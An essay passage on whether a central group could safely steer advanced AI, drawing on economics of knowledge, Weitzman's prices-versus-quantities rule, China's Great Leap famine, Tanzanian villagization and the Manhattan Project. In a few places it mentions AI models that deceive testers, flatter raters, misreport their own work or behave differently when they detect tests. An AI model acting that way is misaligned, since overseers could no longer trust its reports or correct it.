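A planner might try to skip this step by simulating the market with AI traders. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested a small part of this idea. Three AI traders received private clues about a yes-or-no question and then bet on the answer, which could be worked out from all the clues together. With perfect trading, the market would end up giving the right answer a probability of 1. The typical market came close in the two easier versions of the task but reached only 0.73 in a harder one. It reached 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest version, where traders had to reason about what others knew about what others knew.

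Stronger models in April 2026 did better on everything except the hardest version, where they made fewer confident errors but weren't right more often. People also struggle with more than two steps of such reasoning, so this weakness isn't specific to AI, and models have improved since. The bigger problem for the planner is that Galanis gave the traders their clues. In a simulated economy, the planner would have to supply the facts that real traders find for themselves.

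A centre could instead run real experiments, though it is unclear whether one organization could explore as widely as many independent ones. It would have some advantages, since it could avoid funding several teams that make the same mistake and could set up competition deliberately. DeepMind did the latter to train AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It had a league of different agents play each other under one master program.

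Somebody has to decide which experiments deserve support, and good ideas often look bad at first. Suppose ten funders judge independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of seeing the merit in a strange idea. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If a single funder decides, or if all ten consult identical copies of one AI, the chance is only 20 percent. A centre could appoint ten evaluators who disagree, but it would have to let them fund projects that its leaders consider hopeless, and it would become more like a distributed system as it gave them more freedom.

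Independent organizations can lose this advantage too. Daron Acemoglu warned in a 2023 Project Syndicate article that much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same AI model. Millions of separate decision-makers are less independent than they appear if they all ask one model what to do.

Having many independent developers also makes it more likely that somebody will run a dangerous experiment, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of mistaking a deadly experiment for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them runs it is 89 percent. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) makes a related objection to Hayek's faith in markets, arguing that the benefits of competitive innovation are ambiguous because nobody can predict its consequences. When a new tape player fails, its maker loses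 some money and everyone else learns from the failure, but a failed experiment with superintelligence might kill everyone.

### When a fixed limit works better than a price

A centre can also leave most decisions to others and control only one thing, such as how much pollution a factory emits. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked whether the centre should fix the quantity or set a price, such as a pollution tax, and let the producer choose the quantity. This is a narrower question than whether to have a centre at all, because the centre sets either the price or the quantity. Setting the right price takes just as much information as setting the right quantity, but a price lets the producer respond to costs that the centre couldn't foresee.

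In this example, the good that a factory produces is clean air. *C″* is the slope of marginal cost, or how fast the cost of one more unit rises as output grows. *B″* is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the last. The centre chooses the price or quantity that looks best on average, and marginal cost then turns out to be θ higher than expected.

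Under a fixed quantity, the factory produces the planned amount regardless. Under a price, it reduces output by θ/*C″*, which saves θ²/(2*C″*) even after subtracting the lost output at the planned price. But as output falls, each missing unit is worth more than the planned price, and this costs society −*B″*θ²/(2*C″*²). The same sums work when costs are lower than expected. If σ² is the average of θ², the price's average advantage over the quantity is

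σ²/(2*C″*) + σ²*B″*/(2*C″*²) = σ²(*B″* + *C″*)/(2*C″*²)

With σ² = 4 and *C″* = 2, the result depends on how steep the benefits are:

| *B″* | Average saving from letting the factory adjust | Average loss from missing the planned output | Advantage of the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −6 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Setting a quantity is better than setting a price when missing the target slightly does a lot of harm. Weitzman imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would get the cheapest planes, but too few might turn up. He also mentions ball bearings, because a shortage of one specialized type can leave a whole chain of factories idle.

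A price works better with several producers, provided their costs don't all move together. If four smaller factories have unrelated costs and the same combined cost curve, their errors partly cancel, and the loss of 3 in the last row falls to 0.75, which makes the price better by 0.25. If their costs all rise and fall together, the price's advantage stays at −2. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the basic rule to several governments whose pollution affects each other. When their uncertainties are independent, each government should still compare its own two slopes, so the rule is useful even without a single centre.

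Applying Weitzman's result to AI takes some guesswork, since he wasn't writing about it. If the danger from a model rises steeply once it can escape human control, his reasoning favours a fixed limit on training, like the permit MacAskill's project would require above 10²⁷ computing operations. A charge would make more sense for harms that grow gradually, such as the strain data centres put on electricity supplies.

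The analogy fails in one way that strengthens the case for limits. Extra clean air from one factory can make up for dirty air from another, which is why having many producers favours the price, but one AI company's caution doesn't make up for a catastrophe caused by another. But a fixed limit works only if the centre knows roughly where the danger begins. A limit set too high would let a dangerous model through, and better algorithms could make a once-safe amount of computing power dangerous.

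### What someone steering AI has to know

Some of the necessary knowledge is technical, such as how much computing power a training run uses, how well a model can hack, and whether it deceives its testers. Hayek was willing to leave this kind of knowledge to experts. A single laboratory can hold much of it, and a few hundred inspectors could probably collect it from several laboratories.

The centre would still have some trouble gathering the knowledge it needs. An engineer may have a hunch about why a training run went wrong but be unable to explain it. A company that would have to pay for a safeguard also has a reason to exaggerate its cost. Weitzman noted that producers have an incentive to distort such information at the planning stage, whether the centre sets prices or quantities.

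Knowledge of AI's effects is much more scattered. A nurse may be the first to notice that doctors have stopped questioning an AI's diagnoses, and a teacher may see which pupils have stopped learning to write. AI companies have vast records of how people use their models, far more data than any planner had in 1945. But these records mostly show what people asked and what the model did, and may not show what happened to a patient afterwards. Many effects can't be known before a model's release because they come from uses people haven't found yet.

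What people want is the hardest knowledge to collect. Hayek wrote that the economic problem involves ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", and *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) extends his argument about scattered knowledge to ethics. Planning software usually takes the goals of the plan as given, as in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that combining many people's preferences and acting on them can easily be too much for any single coordinator, so it considers markets of AI agents more practical.

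An AI could interview everyone on Earth, which no past government could do. That would greatly help the centre learn the preferences people already have. But few people have thought about how they would want to live if AI did all the work, and many would change their minds after trying it. People would also disagree, and collecting more data wouldn't settle whose wishes should count for more.

How serious the knowledge problem is therefore depends on the central group's job. Stopping a training run mostly requires technical facts. Choosing the goals of a superintelligence, or running an economy with one, would require knowledge of effects and values that no laboratory can observe. The job of the small group in Yudkowsky's argument falls in between. The group could find out where the world's AI chips are, but it would also have to predict how governments and billions of people would react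 when the chips stopped working.

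## What failed central plans show

In the twentieth century, several governments tried to redesign the lives of millions of people through central plans, some of which ended in mass death. These failures are evidence against having a small group steer the transition to advanced AI only if that group would fail for the same reasons.

### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), argues that the worst disasters of this kind need four conditions together:

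1. Officials replace complicated local arrangements with standard categories, such as land registers and rows of identical plots, which they can record and control from the centre. Scott calls this making a society "legible".
2. Planners have far too much confidence that science can design a better society. Scott calls this "high modernism" and thinks it borrows the prestige of science without its doubts.
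3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often because of a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

Scott explains why the plans fail with an example from industrial disputes. Workers can nearly halt a factory by following every rule to the letter, because production depends on shortcuts and improvisation that nobody has written down. A plan for a village leaves out the same kind of know-how, and it does even worse if officials forbid people to improvise. Hayek made a similar argument about scattered knowledge, but Scott doesn't share Hayek's enthusiasm for markets. He thinks large companies simplify the world as drastically as states do, except that their simplifications have to be profitable.

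He isn't against all planning either. He says planners with the same ideas could bring about useful reforms where they had to negotiate with organized citizens.

### The Great Leap Forward

In November 1957 China's leader, Mao Zedong, announced that the country would overtake Britain in fifteen years. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had argued for a slower pace. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) recounts that early in 1958 Mao made both planners confess their mistakes, while cautious provincial leaders lost their posts and enthusiasts were promoted.

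Mao then launched the Great Leap Forward. He wanted to double steel output in one year, from 5.3 to 10.7 million tons. Officials merged farms into huge communes, confiscated even small family plots and made people eat in communal dining halls. Villagers gave up their pots and tools for smelting. About 41 million people left farming between 1957 and 1958.

Local officials competed to report miraculous harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September a claim from Guangdong put rice at about 450 tonnes per hectare. Shandong province reported roughly four times its real grain output, and even Jilin, the most accurate of the 22 provinces with figures, exaggerated by 13 percent. According to a reference article from EBSCO, the government announced a national total of 375 million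 tons when farmers had grown only about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the supposed surplus and proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959.

Each autumn the state collected grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. It had banned private trade, so villagers couldn't buy food elsewhere. In the table below, the harvests and the share collected come from *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* (Bernstein 1984). That share includes grain the state later sold back to villages. The deaths come from Fan and colleagues, whose yearly figures add up to a total near the low end of published estimates.

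| Year | Grain harvest (million tonnes) | Share collected | Estimated famine deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 195 | 28% | – |
| 1958 | 200 | 31% | Under 1 million |
| 1959 | 170 | 45% | Over 4 million |
| 1960 | 143.5 | 39% | Over 10 million |
| 1961 | 147.5 | 29% | About 2 million |

China's leaders had a chance to stop the Great Leap Forward in the summer of 1959. Mao had already allowed a partial retreat from the communes, and most officials who met at Lushan that July wanted to extend it. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, politely raised their worries with Mao. Mao denounced him as the head of an anti-party clique, and leaders who had agreed with Peng turned on him, as Scott describes in a 2012 review for the London Review of Books. The party then purged people who kept objecting, all the way down to the villages. That autumn the state took its largest share of the harvest.

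Most of the victims died between January and April 1960. People ate bark, insects and unripe crops, and militiamen stopped those who tried to flee. In Xinyang, one of the worst-hit areas, local party officials had the post office hold back more than 12,000 letters asking for help. Mao received a frank report on Xinyang in October 1960. The government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside in 1961, began importing food and abandoned the most extreme policies.

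Nobody knows how many people died in China's Great Famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates from 16.5 to 45 million. The Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward* uses 30 million, or about one in twenty Chinese. The highest figure comes from the historian Frank Dikötter. According to Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, Dikötter took the top of the range that specialist demographers had proposed, 18 to 32.5 million, and raised it substantially because local archives recorded more deaths than published local histories. But the archives don't separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, so the famine toll depends on how many people would have died anyway. Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per 1,000 a year. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, since less than a decade earlier the rate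 had probably been about 25. In a population of 650 million, assuming a rate of 15 instead would remove nearly 10 million deaths from a three-year toll.

### How enough food became a famine

Meng and colleagues show that the famine can't be fully explained by a failed harvest and the state taking too much of what was left. They studied 19 of China's 24 provinces, which had about 87 percent of the famine deaths, using official figures that the government corrected after Mao's death. They estimated that the average person needed 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the survival level. The state would have had to take 73 percent of the harvest to push the average below that level.

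So the food must have been very unevenly distributed. Death rates varied far more between provinces during the famine than in other years. To compare counties within provinces, Meng and colleagues used the 1990 census to count people born in each county around the time of the famine, since a worse famine means fewer births and fewer surviving children. Places better suited to growing grain suffered more, which wasn't true in normal years. Because officials had lied about harvests, the main tests estimate each province's output from its weather, soil, land and population.

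Their explanation is about how the state decided what to collect. It aimed to take everything above what a region needed, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also fixed the amounts in advance. Officials often needed more than a year to check a harvest, so in practice they based their targets on output from two or more years before. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tons of food. The planners expect a bad year one time in five, and collect the same amount whatever happens:

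| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Amount the state takes every year | 106 | 29 | – |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year the two regions together keep 201 tons, just above the 200 they need, but people in Region A starve. A's harvest has fallen by 50 tons and B's by only 34. The collectors still take the same amount, so people in the city eat as well as before and the villages bear the whole loss.

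Meng and colleagues estimate that this system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. Output per person fell by about 15 percent in 1959, and a flexible system could have spread that loss without mass starvation. On their estimate, more than half of the deaths had other causes. Li and Yang's *The Great Leap Forward* (2005) attributes 61 percent of the collapse in output to government policies. China's net grain exports also reached a record 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, enough to keep about 50 million people alive for a year at 804 calories a day.

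The finding about productive regions is open to dispute. Ó Gráda found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell furthest, though he warns that this result relies on official harvest data. The two findings may be partly compatible, since a region can grow a lot of grain per person and still be poor.

Fixed targets did reduce the incentive to misreport harvests. Some local leaders understated their harvests to keep more food, while others exaggerated to win promotion, and both had less to gain if the state was going to take a fixed amount anyway. A flexible system would have needed honest reports or good inspectors, and China had few of either. After the famine the government kept much the same system but took far less. Its share of the harvest, after subtracting the grain it sold back, fell from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965, and later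 drops of 5 to 10 percent in output per person caused no famine. So a centre that can't adjust quickly can still avoid disaster if it leaves enough slack for its own mistakes.

### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues tried to infer who knew about the famine from how officials handled grain. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, while provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 officials in the worst-hit provinces were selling more back, but Beijing didn't favour those provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government largely didn't. Beijing had no good way to check provincial reports. Grain had no market price that could rise as food ran short, the press was full of miracle stories, and local officials staged the tours they gave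 visiting leaders.

But the same pattern would appear if Beijing knew and chose to feed the cities first. In August 1961 Zhou told the party's Central Committee that it had to "tighten the countryside to protect the cities". Scott finds it inconceivable that Mao was unaware of the communes' massive problems by the time of Lushan, while Ó Gráda thinks the leaders grasped the scale of the deaths rather late. The leaders probably knew that something was badly wrong but had made it too dangerous for anyone to tell them how bad it was. Mao complained, "Why won't they tell me the truth?" Officials one level below him had the information, so punishing bad news did more harm than any lack of facts.

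Bernstein contrasts this with the Soviet famine of 1932–33. Stalin's government took as much grain as it could, regardless of the harm to peasants, and treated those who held some back as enemies. Better information would have done little to restrain it. Bernstein argues that the Chinese state took too much largely because it believed false reports. This makes the Chinese case more worrying for people who trust a well-meaning central group, because it shows that leaders can cause a famine without intending to.

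### Villagization in Tanzania

Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, wanted scattered farmers to move into villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. He also hoped they would farm together and use tractors. At first he insisted that people should join by choice, but most didn't want to, and in December 1973 he made living in villages compulsory.

In a regional trial in 1970, planning teams had spent one day on each village, and the national campaign stretched them even further. According to Scott, officials often put villages beside main roads, where they were easy to supervise, even if the soil was poor or firewood and water were far away. Farmers who now lived far from their fields couldn't guard their crops against pests. Crowding people and animals together encouraged cholera and livestock disease. Officials burned many houses to stop the owners from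 going back.

Nyerere followed the campaign mostly through statistics. He reported that about 2 million people lived in villages in 1973, 9 million in June 1975, and later 13 million in 7,684 villages. A site counted as a village even if it was only a few truckloads of angry farmers who had been left beside some surveyors' stakes. One official had planned to proceed more selectively but dropped the plan when other regions reported that they were nearly finished.

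Missing information seems to have mattered more in Tanzania than in China. Farmers had adapted to local soils and floods in ways that no official had recorded, and Scott thinks the government couldn't have collected this knowledge even with more time and more courtesy. The government also silenced people who could have helped. Starting in 1960, fifteen villages in the south-west had set up their own cooperatives, and Nyerere had praised one of them as a model. When the government ordered every family there to grow an acre of tobacco, they protested that it was hard work for no profit. In 1968 the government banned their association and seized its property.

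Tanzania's campaign was much less deadly than Soviet collectivization. Scott attributes this to a fairly weak state that was unwilling to use Stalin's methods, and to farmers who in effect undid parts of the plan by running away, smuggling goods and trading unofficially. This supports his claim that a full-scale disaster requires a society unable to resist. But Nyerere, unlike Stalin, also wasn't trying to use village grain to support a steel boom, which may matter just as much.

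### Objections to Scott

Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they can't show how often such plans fail. A fair test would also include plans with similar features that worked. Some wartime and vaccine projects succeeded under strong central direction.

Another critique, *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets*, argues that Scott should have criticized the authoritarian state first and foremost. It compares listing his four conditions to blaming a wildfire on dry brush, a drought, wind and an arsonist, where the arsonist is the state. Scott partly agrees. He says standard categories and overconfident planners become lethal only when an authoritarian state backs them. Democracies and companies can still learn from these cases, because their leaders can also discourage people from reporting bad news.

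Standardization also saves lives. Scott accepts that it makes public health measures and poor relief possible, but his examples don't show how large the benefits can be. Ó Gráda notes that by 1958 China had virtually eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera and had immunized people on a large scale. If the death rate had fallen as far as Dikötter assumes, the same government would have saved over 30 million lives in less than a decade.

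The Chinese government also knew too little about its villages, and Meng and colleagues blame the inflexible grain system partly on a shortage of trained staff. A state with reliable harvest figures and good roads could have moved food to Region A before anyone starved. In this case, making society more legible might have prevented the disaster, provided the leaders were willing to believe the figures.

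Terrible disasters also happen under weak states. Historians often put the deaths from China's nineteenth-century Taiping Rebellion at 20 million, mostly from famine and disease, and contemporaries claimed that the North China famine of 1876–79 killed another 9.5 to 13 million. Ó Gráda warns against taking such old estimates literally but thinks they convey the scale. These disasters show that avoiding strong central governments doesn't keep people safe, though they don't refute Scott, who was explaining disasters caused by ambitious states.

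### Which of these dangers a small AI group would share

A secret AI project would struggle to check reports, as Beijing did, because no outsiders could contradict its staff. If an executive wanted to believe that a model was safe, employees who disagreed would have to tell someone who could replace them.

People defer to leaders even when they wouldn't be imprisoned for disagreeing. Scott says that so many doubters resigned or lost their jobs during the Vietnam War that Lyndon Johnson's White House became an echo chamber. Fan and colleagues mention that the head of Lehman Brothers fired two chief risk managers who disagreed with him shortly before the bank collapsed in 2008. They also cite a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which workers slant their reports towards what the boss already believes because their rewards depend on the boss's opinion. A boss who understands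 this can correct for the slant, but Mao apparently didn't correct for it enough.

AI agents could make the problem worse. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, so a model may learn to report what its raters want to hear. Copies of one model might do the research, check it and summarize it for the leaders. If that model reported on its own work as unreliably as GPT-6.1 Astra does, the same false optimism could enter at every stage.

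Putting everyone in one organization doesn't end competition either. Chinese provinces and Tanzanian regions competed within a single hierarchy because their superiors rewarded the biggest numbers. Teams in a merged AI project could do the same if reporting high test scores got them more computing power.

In other ways the comparison is unfair to an AI group. The group can train a model without knowing the soil in thousands of villages. China's government needed more than a year to check a harvest, while a laboratory can often repeat a test within days, though this helps less if the model can detect tests and behaves differently during them. The group's employees can also resign, whereas Chinese peasants couldn't leave their villages. But these advantages apply mainly to building AI. If a group used its AI to shut down foreign data centres or run an economy, the people affected might be unable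 to resist.

The greatest difference is the chance to recover. China's leaders changed course in 1961, after millions of people had died, and the survivors could rebuild. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment has to work on the first critical try, an AI group couldn't correct its mistake. It would need slack beforehand, such as a lead long enough to stop for several months when a test gives a worrying result.

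## What successful centralized projects show

Strong central direction has also produced some famous successes. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, Apollo landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed helped get Covid-19 vaccines to Americans within a year of the country's first cases. The US government provided money for each project, and a few officials made the final decisions about how to spend it. But they left much of the work, and some of the choices, to competing teams.

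Most of the costs and dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* and from GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | About $13 billion by the end of 2020 |
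| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% | About 0.06% |
| Duration | 1942–46, first bomb test in July 1945 | 1960–73, first landing in July 1969 | Began in May 2020, first vaccinations in December 2020 |
| People | Over 100,000 at the peak | About 400,000 at the peak, mostly at contractors | A small government staff, with vaccine companies doing most of the work |
| Chain of command | General Leslie Groves, under a policy committee and the president | NASA's administrator, under the president | Joint leaders from the defence and health departments |

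The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's total cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars, while *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) gives about $290 billion in 2025 dollars for just the years up to the first landing. Ordinary inflation explains only part of the gap, so the two figures must also include different costs or use different price indexes.

### Parallel routes to the atomic bomb

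President Roosevelt left broad policy on the atomic bomb to five people, including the vice-president and the secretary of war. From September 1942 Groves, an army engineer, ran the project under them. Within two days he had acted to get a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated over (U.S. Department of Energy, 2010). When copper ran short, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make magnet coils.

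Nobody knew the best way to make the explosive material. A bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, while plutonium can be produced in a reactor. In May 1942 a scientific committee compared four methods, three for separating uranium and one for making plutonium. It couldn't decide which was best, so it recommended pursuing all four at once. University laboratories competed to show that their methods worked. In November Groves and his advisers cancelled one method, the centrifuge, because its parts kept breaking, and decided to go straight to building full-size plants for the other three.

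Suppose each method has a 50 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 75 percent with two methods, 87.5 percent with three and about 94 percent with four. Each added method raises that chance half as much as the one before. Early research at the RAND Corporation similarly concluded that attempts beyond three or four add little.

But *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) shows that the methods turned out to be more than competing alternatives. By the spring of 1944, no method of separating uranium was producing material pure enough for the project's main bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another. The project had plutonium, but this design wouldn't work with it, and no other working design was available.

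Part of the solution came from the navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. There, Philip Abelson had been developing another separation method, thermal diffusion. The project's scientific leaders had looked at his work in 1942 and decided it would take too long to help much. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but Robert Oppenheimer, head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, realized that the other plants could start from this slightly enriched uranium. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns. Abelson's plant had 100. By the spring of 1945 the uranium was passing through three kinds of plant in turn.

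Oppenheimer also reorganized his laboratory in two weeks around a bomb that squeezes plutonium from all sides. Until then, a small group had worked on this design as a backup. The design passed its first test in July 1945.

Both rescues were possible because only Groves had the money and authority to redirect so much work so quickly. But they also depended on small teams that had kept working on ideas that looked second best. One of these teams, Abelson's, was outside Groves's control, and a centre that ran all American nuclear research might have shut it down.

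Groves didn't always know what his own people were doing, either. In 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, started building the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports field in the city without telling Groves or the committee that oversaw the science. When they found out, they took several days to conclude that it posed little danger. The experiment went ahead safely, but merging laboratories into one project hadn't stopped one person from taking a risk on everyone else's behalf.

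### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. NASA directed the work, and companies competed for contracts to build the hardware.

The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant, whereas NASA let its engineers argue about how to reach the Moon and then chose one plan. Wernher von Braun's rocket team first wanted to assemble a spacecraft in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at another NASA centre, thought that a small separate lander would save a lot of weight. In November 1961 he bypassed his superiors and wrote to one of the agency's top officials. NASA adopted the lander the next year, with von Braun's support. Houbolt's dissent improved NASA's plan, while officials who contradicted the plan during the Great Leap Forward lost their jobs.

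NASA also had a chance to learn from its worst mistake. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. The agency flew no crews for more than a year and a half while it redesigned the capsule, and still met Kennedy's deadline.

Operation Warp Speed left more to private companies. It supported six vaccines that used several technologies, so one unexpected problem was unlikely to stop them all. According to a GAO report, the government signed production contracts for all six between July and November 2020, before officials knew which would succeed. Two of the six never gained authorization in the United States.

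Much of the speed came from companies combining trial phases or running them at the same time, and starting large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. The added risk was mostly financial, because companies still tested each vaccine on a small number of people before starting large trials, and the Food and Drug Administration kept its usual power to refuse a vaccine. In December 2020 the agency authorized two, each about 95 percent effective in trials.

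Government officials concentrated on shortages. They gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders, sent army engineers to oversee factory construction, and worked to speed up visas for foreign technicians. Even so, companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of the programme's goal of 300 million.

The first authorized vaccine came from Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech. Pfizer paid for its own share of the development and accepted only an advance order from the programme. For this vaccine, the central programme deserves more credit for guaranteeing a buyer than for directing the research.

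### What the successes had in common

All three programmes had a goal that anyone could check. The tests were whether a bomb exploded, whether astronauts came home, and how many people fell ill in each group of a vaccine trial. The results also came quickly enough to guide the next decision. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a successful moonshot needs a clear plan for reaching its goal as well as a clear goal.

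Successful centralized projects learned much of how to reach their goals from earlier science. According to The National Interest (2025), the Manhattan Project drew on decades of scientific development, and it is a misunderstanding to see it as three years of work. Physicists had published the main facts about nuclear fission before the project began. Similarly, some vaccine companies could use data from other vaccines of the same type.

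But the leaders of the Manhattan Project were still very uncertain. In October 1942 Groves asked how accurately the scientists could estimate the material needed for one bomb. He expected them to be within 25 or 50 percent, but they told him they were within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who doesn't know whether to expect ten guests or a thousand. So "mostly known science" means that experts had good reason to think the goal was possible and knew what to try, but not necessarily how to reach it.

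An outside authority also paid for the projects, so managers didn't have to find customers. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* add that both projects served a single government customer. The projects could succeed without persuading many people and companies to use what they built.

Government money alone doesn't explain success, since some well-funded programmes missed their aims. In January 1971 President Nixon called for an attack on cancer with the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon. That December he began the "War on Cancer", as it came to be called, by signing the National Cancer Act. The act expanded the National Cancer Institute and let its director send budget requests straight to the president. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976.

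The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for an ageing population, instead kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Government-funded research did contribute to better treatments, but nobody in 1971 understood how most cancers began. Cancer is also many different diseases, so there was no single thing to build. Doctors may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment has cured them, whereas the bomb's designers could tell immediately whether a test had worked.

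Japan's Fifth Generation project had a different problem. It bet heavily on one technical approach. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to develop computers that would reason by following logical rules, using many processors at once. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the project received ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers over ten years. The engineers built working machines, but industry had little use for them. Ordinary computers had improved quickly in the meantime, and the AI systems that later succeeded mostly learned from data instead of following logical rules.

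Not everyone agrees that the project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say its main aim was basic research for the whole world, never industrial competitiveness. A New York Times article, excerpted by San José State University, credits the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. These benefits are real, but the project probably didn't have a very clear goal, since people couldn't agree afterwards on what it was for.

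Treleaven argues in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the most valuable part of the project was its plan, because Japan's leading experts gathered the best information from around the world and agreed on where computing was going. Treleaven also thinks the project changed how governments abroad organized research. But agreement among experts can also lead a whole country to make the same bad bet. The Manhattan Project did better partly because its experts couldn't agree on which approach was best.

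American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis had too many goals. It cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo, though it never took as large a share of the economy in a single year as Apollo did. The Congressional Research Service explains that officials wanted a range of energy sources that were commercially viable and good for the environment, and these aims could conflict. The results also had to appeal to private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government body, supported large projects that companies considered too risky. It closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

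These cases are few and famous, so they can't show how often centralized projects succeed. They suggest that money and authority help most when people already agree on what they want and can quickly tell whether they have achieved it.

### What the Manhattan Project did not control

According to the Manhattan Project's own history, written in 1944, prompt action had stopped spies from passing on any substantial information. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) points out that this was wrong. Los Alamos National Laboratory now lists four spies who worked there, and the public learned about the fourth, army technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Another, Theodore Hall, escaped prosecution even after the FBI found out about him. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the government didn't want to reveal in court the secret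 intelligence programme that had exposed him.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes the Manhattan Project's security failures partly to the project's leaders, who cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. They did avoid oversight, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about.

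The Soviet Union would probably have built an atomic bomb within a few years even without espionage. But in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says espionage made the Soviet project much faster and cheaper, because its scientists could avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans. This is an easily overlooked drawback of exploring many routes at once, since a thief can learn from every failure with almost none of the money or effort the original project spent.

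The people who built the bomb also had little say in how the government used it. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't building one. The work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Leo Szilard had helped persuade Roosevelt to support atomic research. In July 1945, he and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on publicly stated terms. They warned of a world in which rival powers had such weapons without any controls on them. Truman probably never saw the petition, and he approved the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

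Arguably, an elected president rather than the engineers should make such a decision. But people who join an AI project because they trust its purpose should expect that purpose to change, and they may not get a vote on the change.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. The two countries then spent decades building thousands more. So the Manhattan Project produced the first bomb but didn't give the United States lasting control of the technology. A superintelligence might be different because, unlike a bomb, it could help its owner extend the lead.

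### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who propose a Manhattan Project for AI usually have the original's speed in mind. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the nuclear policy scholar Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She says analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: the Manhattan Project framing, the control of weapons, and the safety of the two technologies.

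Gibbons does find the analogy helpful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear missile kills people directly, whereas she expects a released model to cause harm later, through people who misuse it. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with AI's dangers. A project built for speed would reduce that time unless its leaders were willing to use their lead to slow down.

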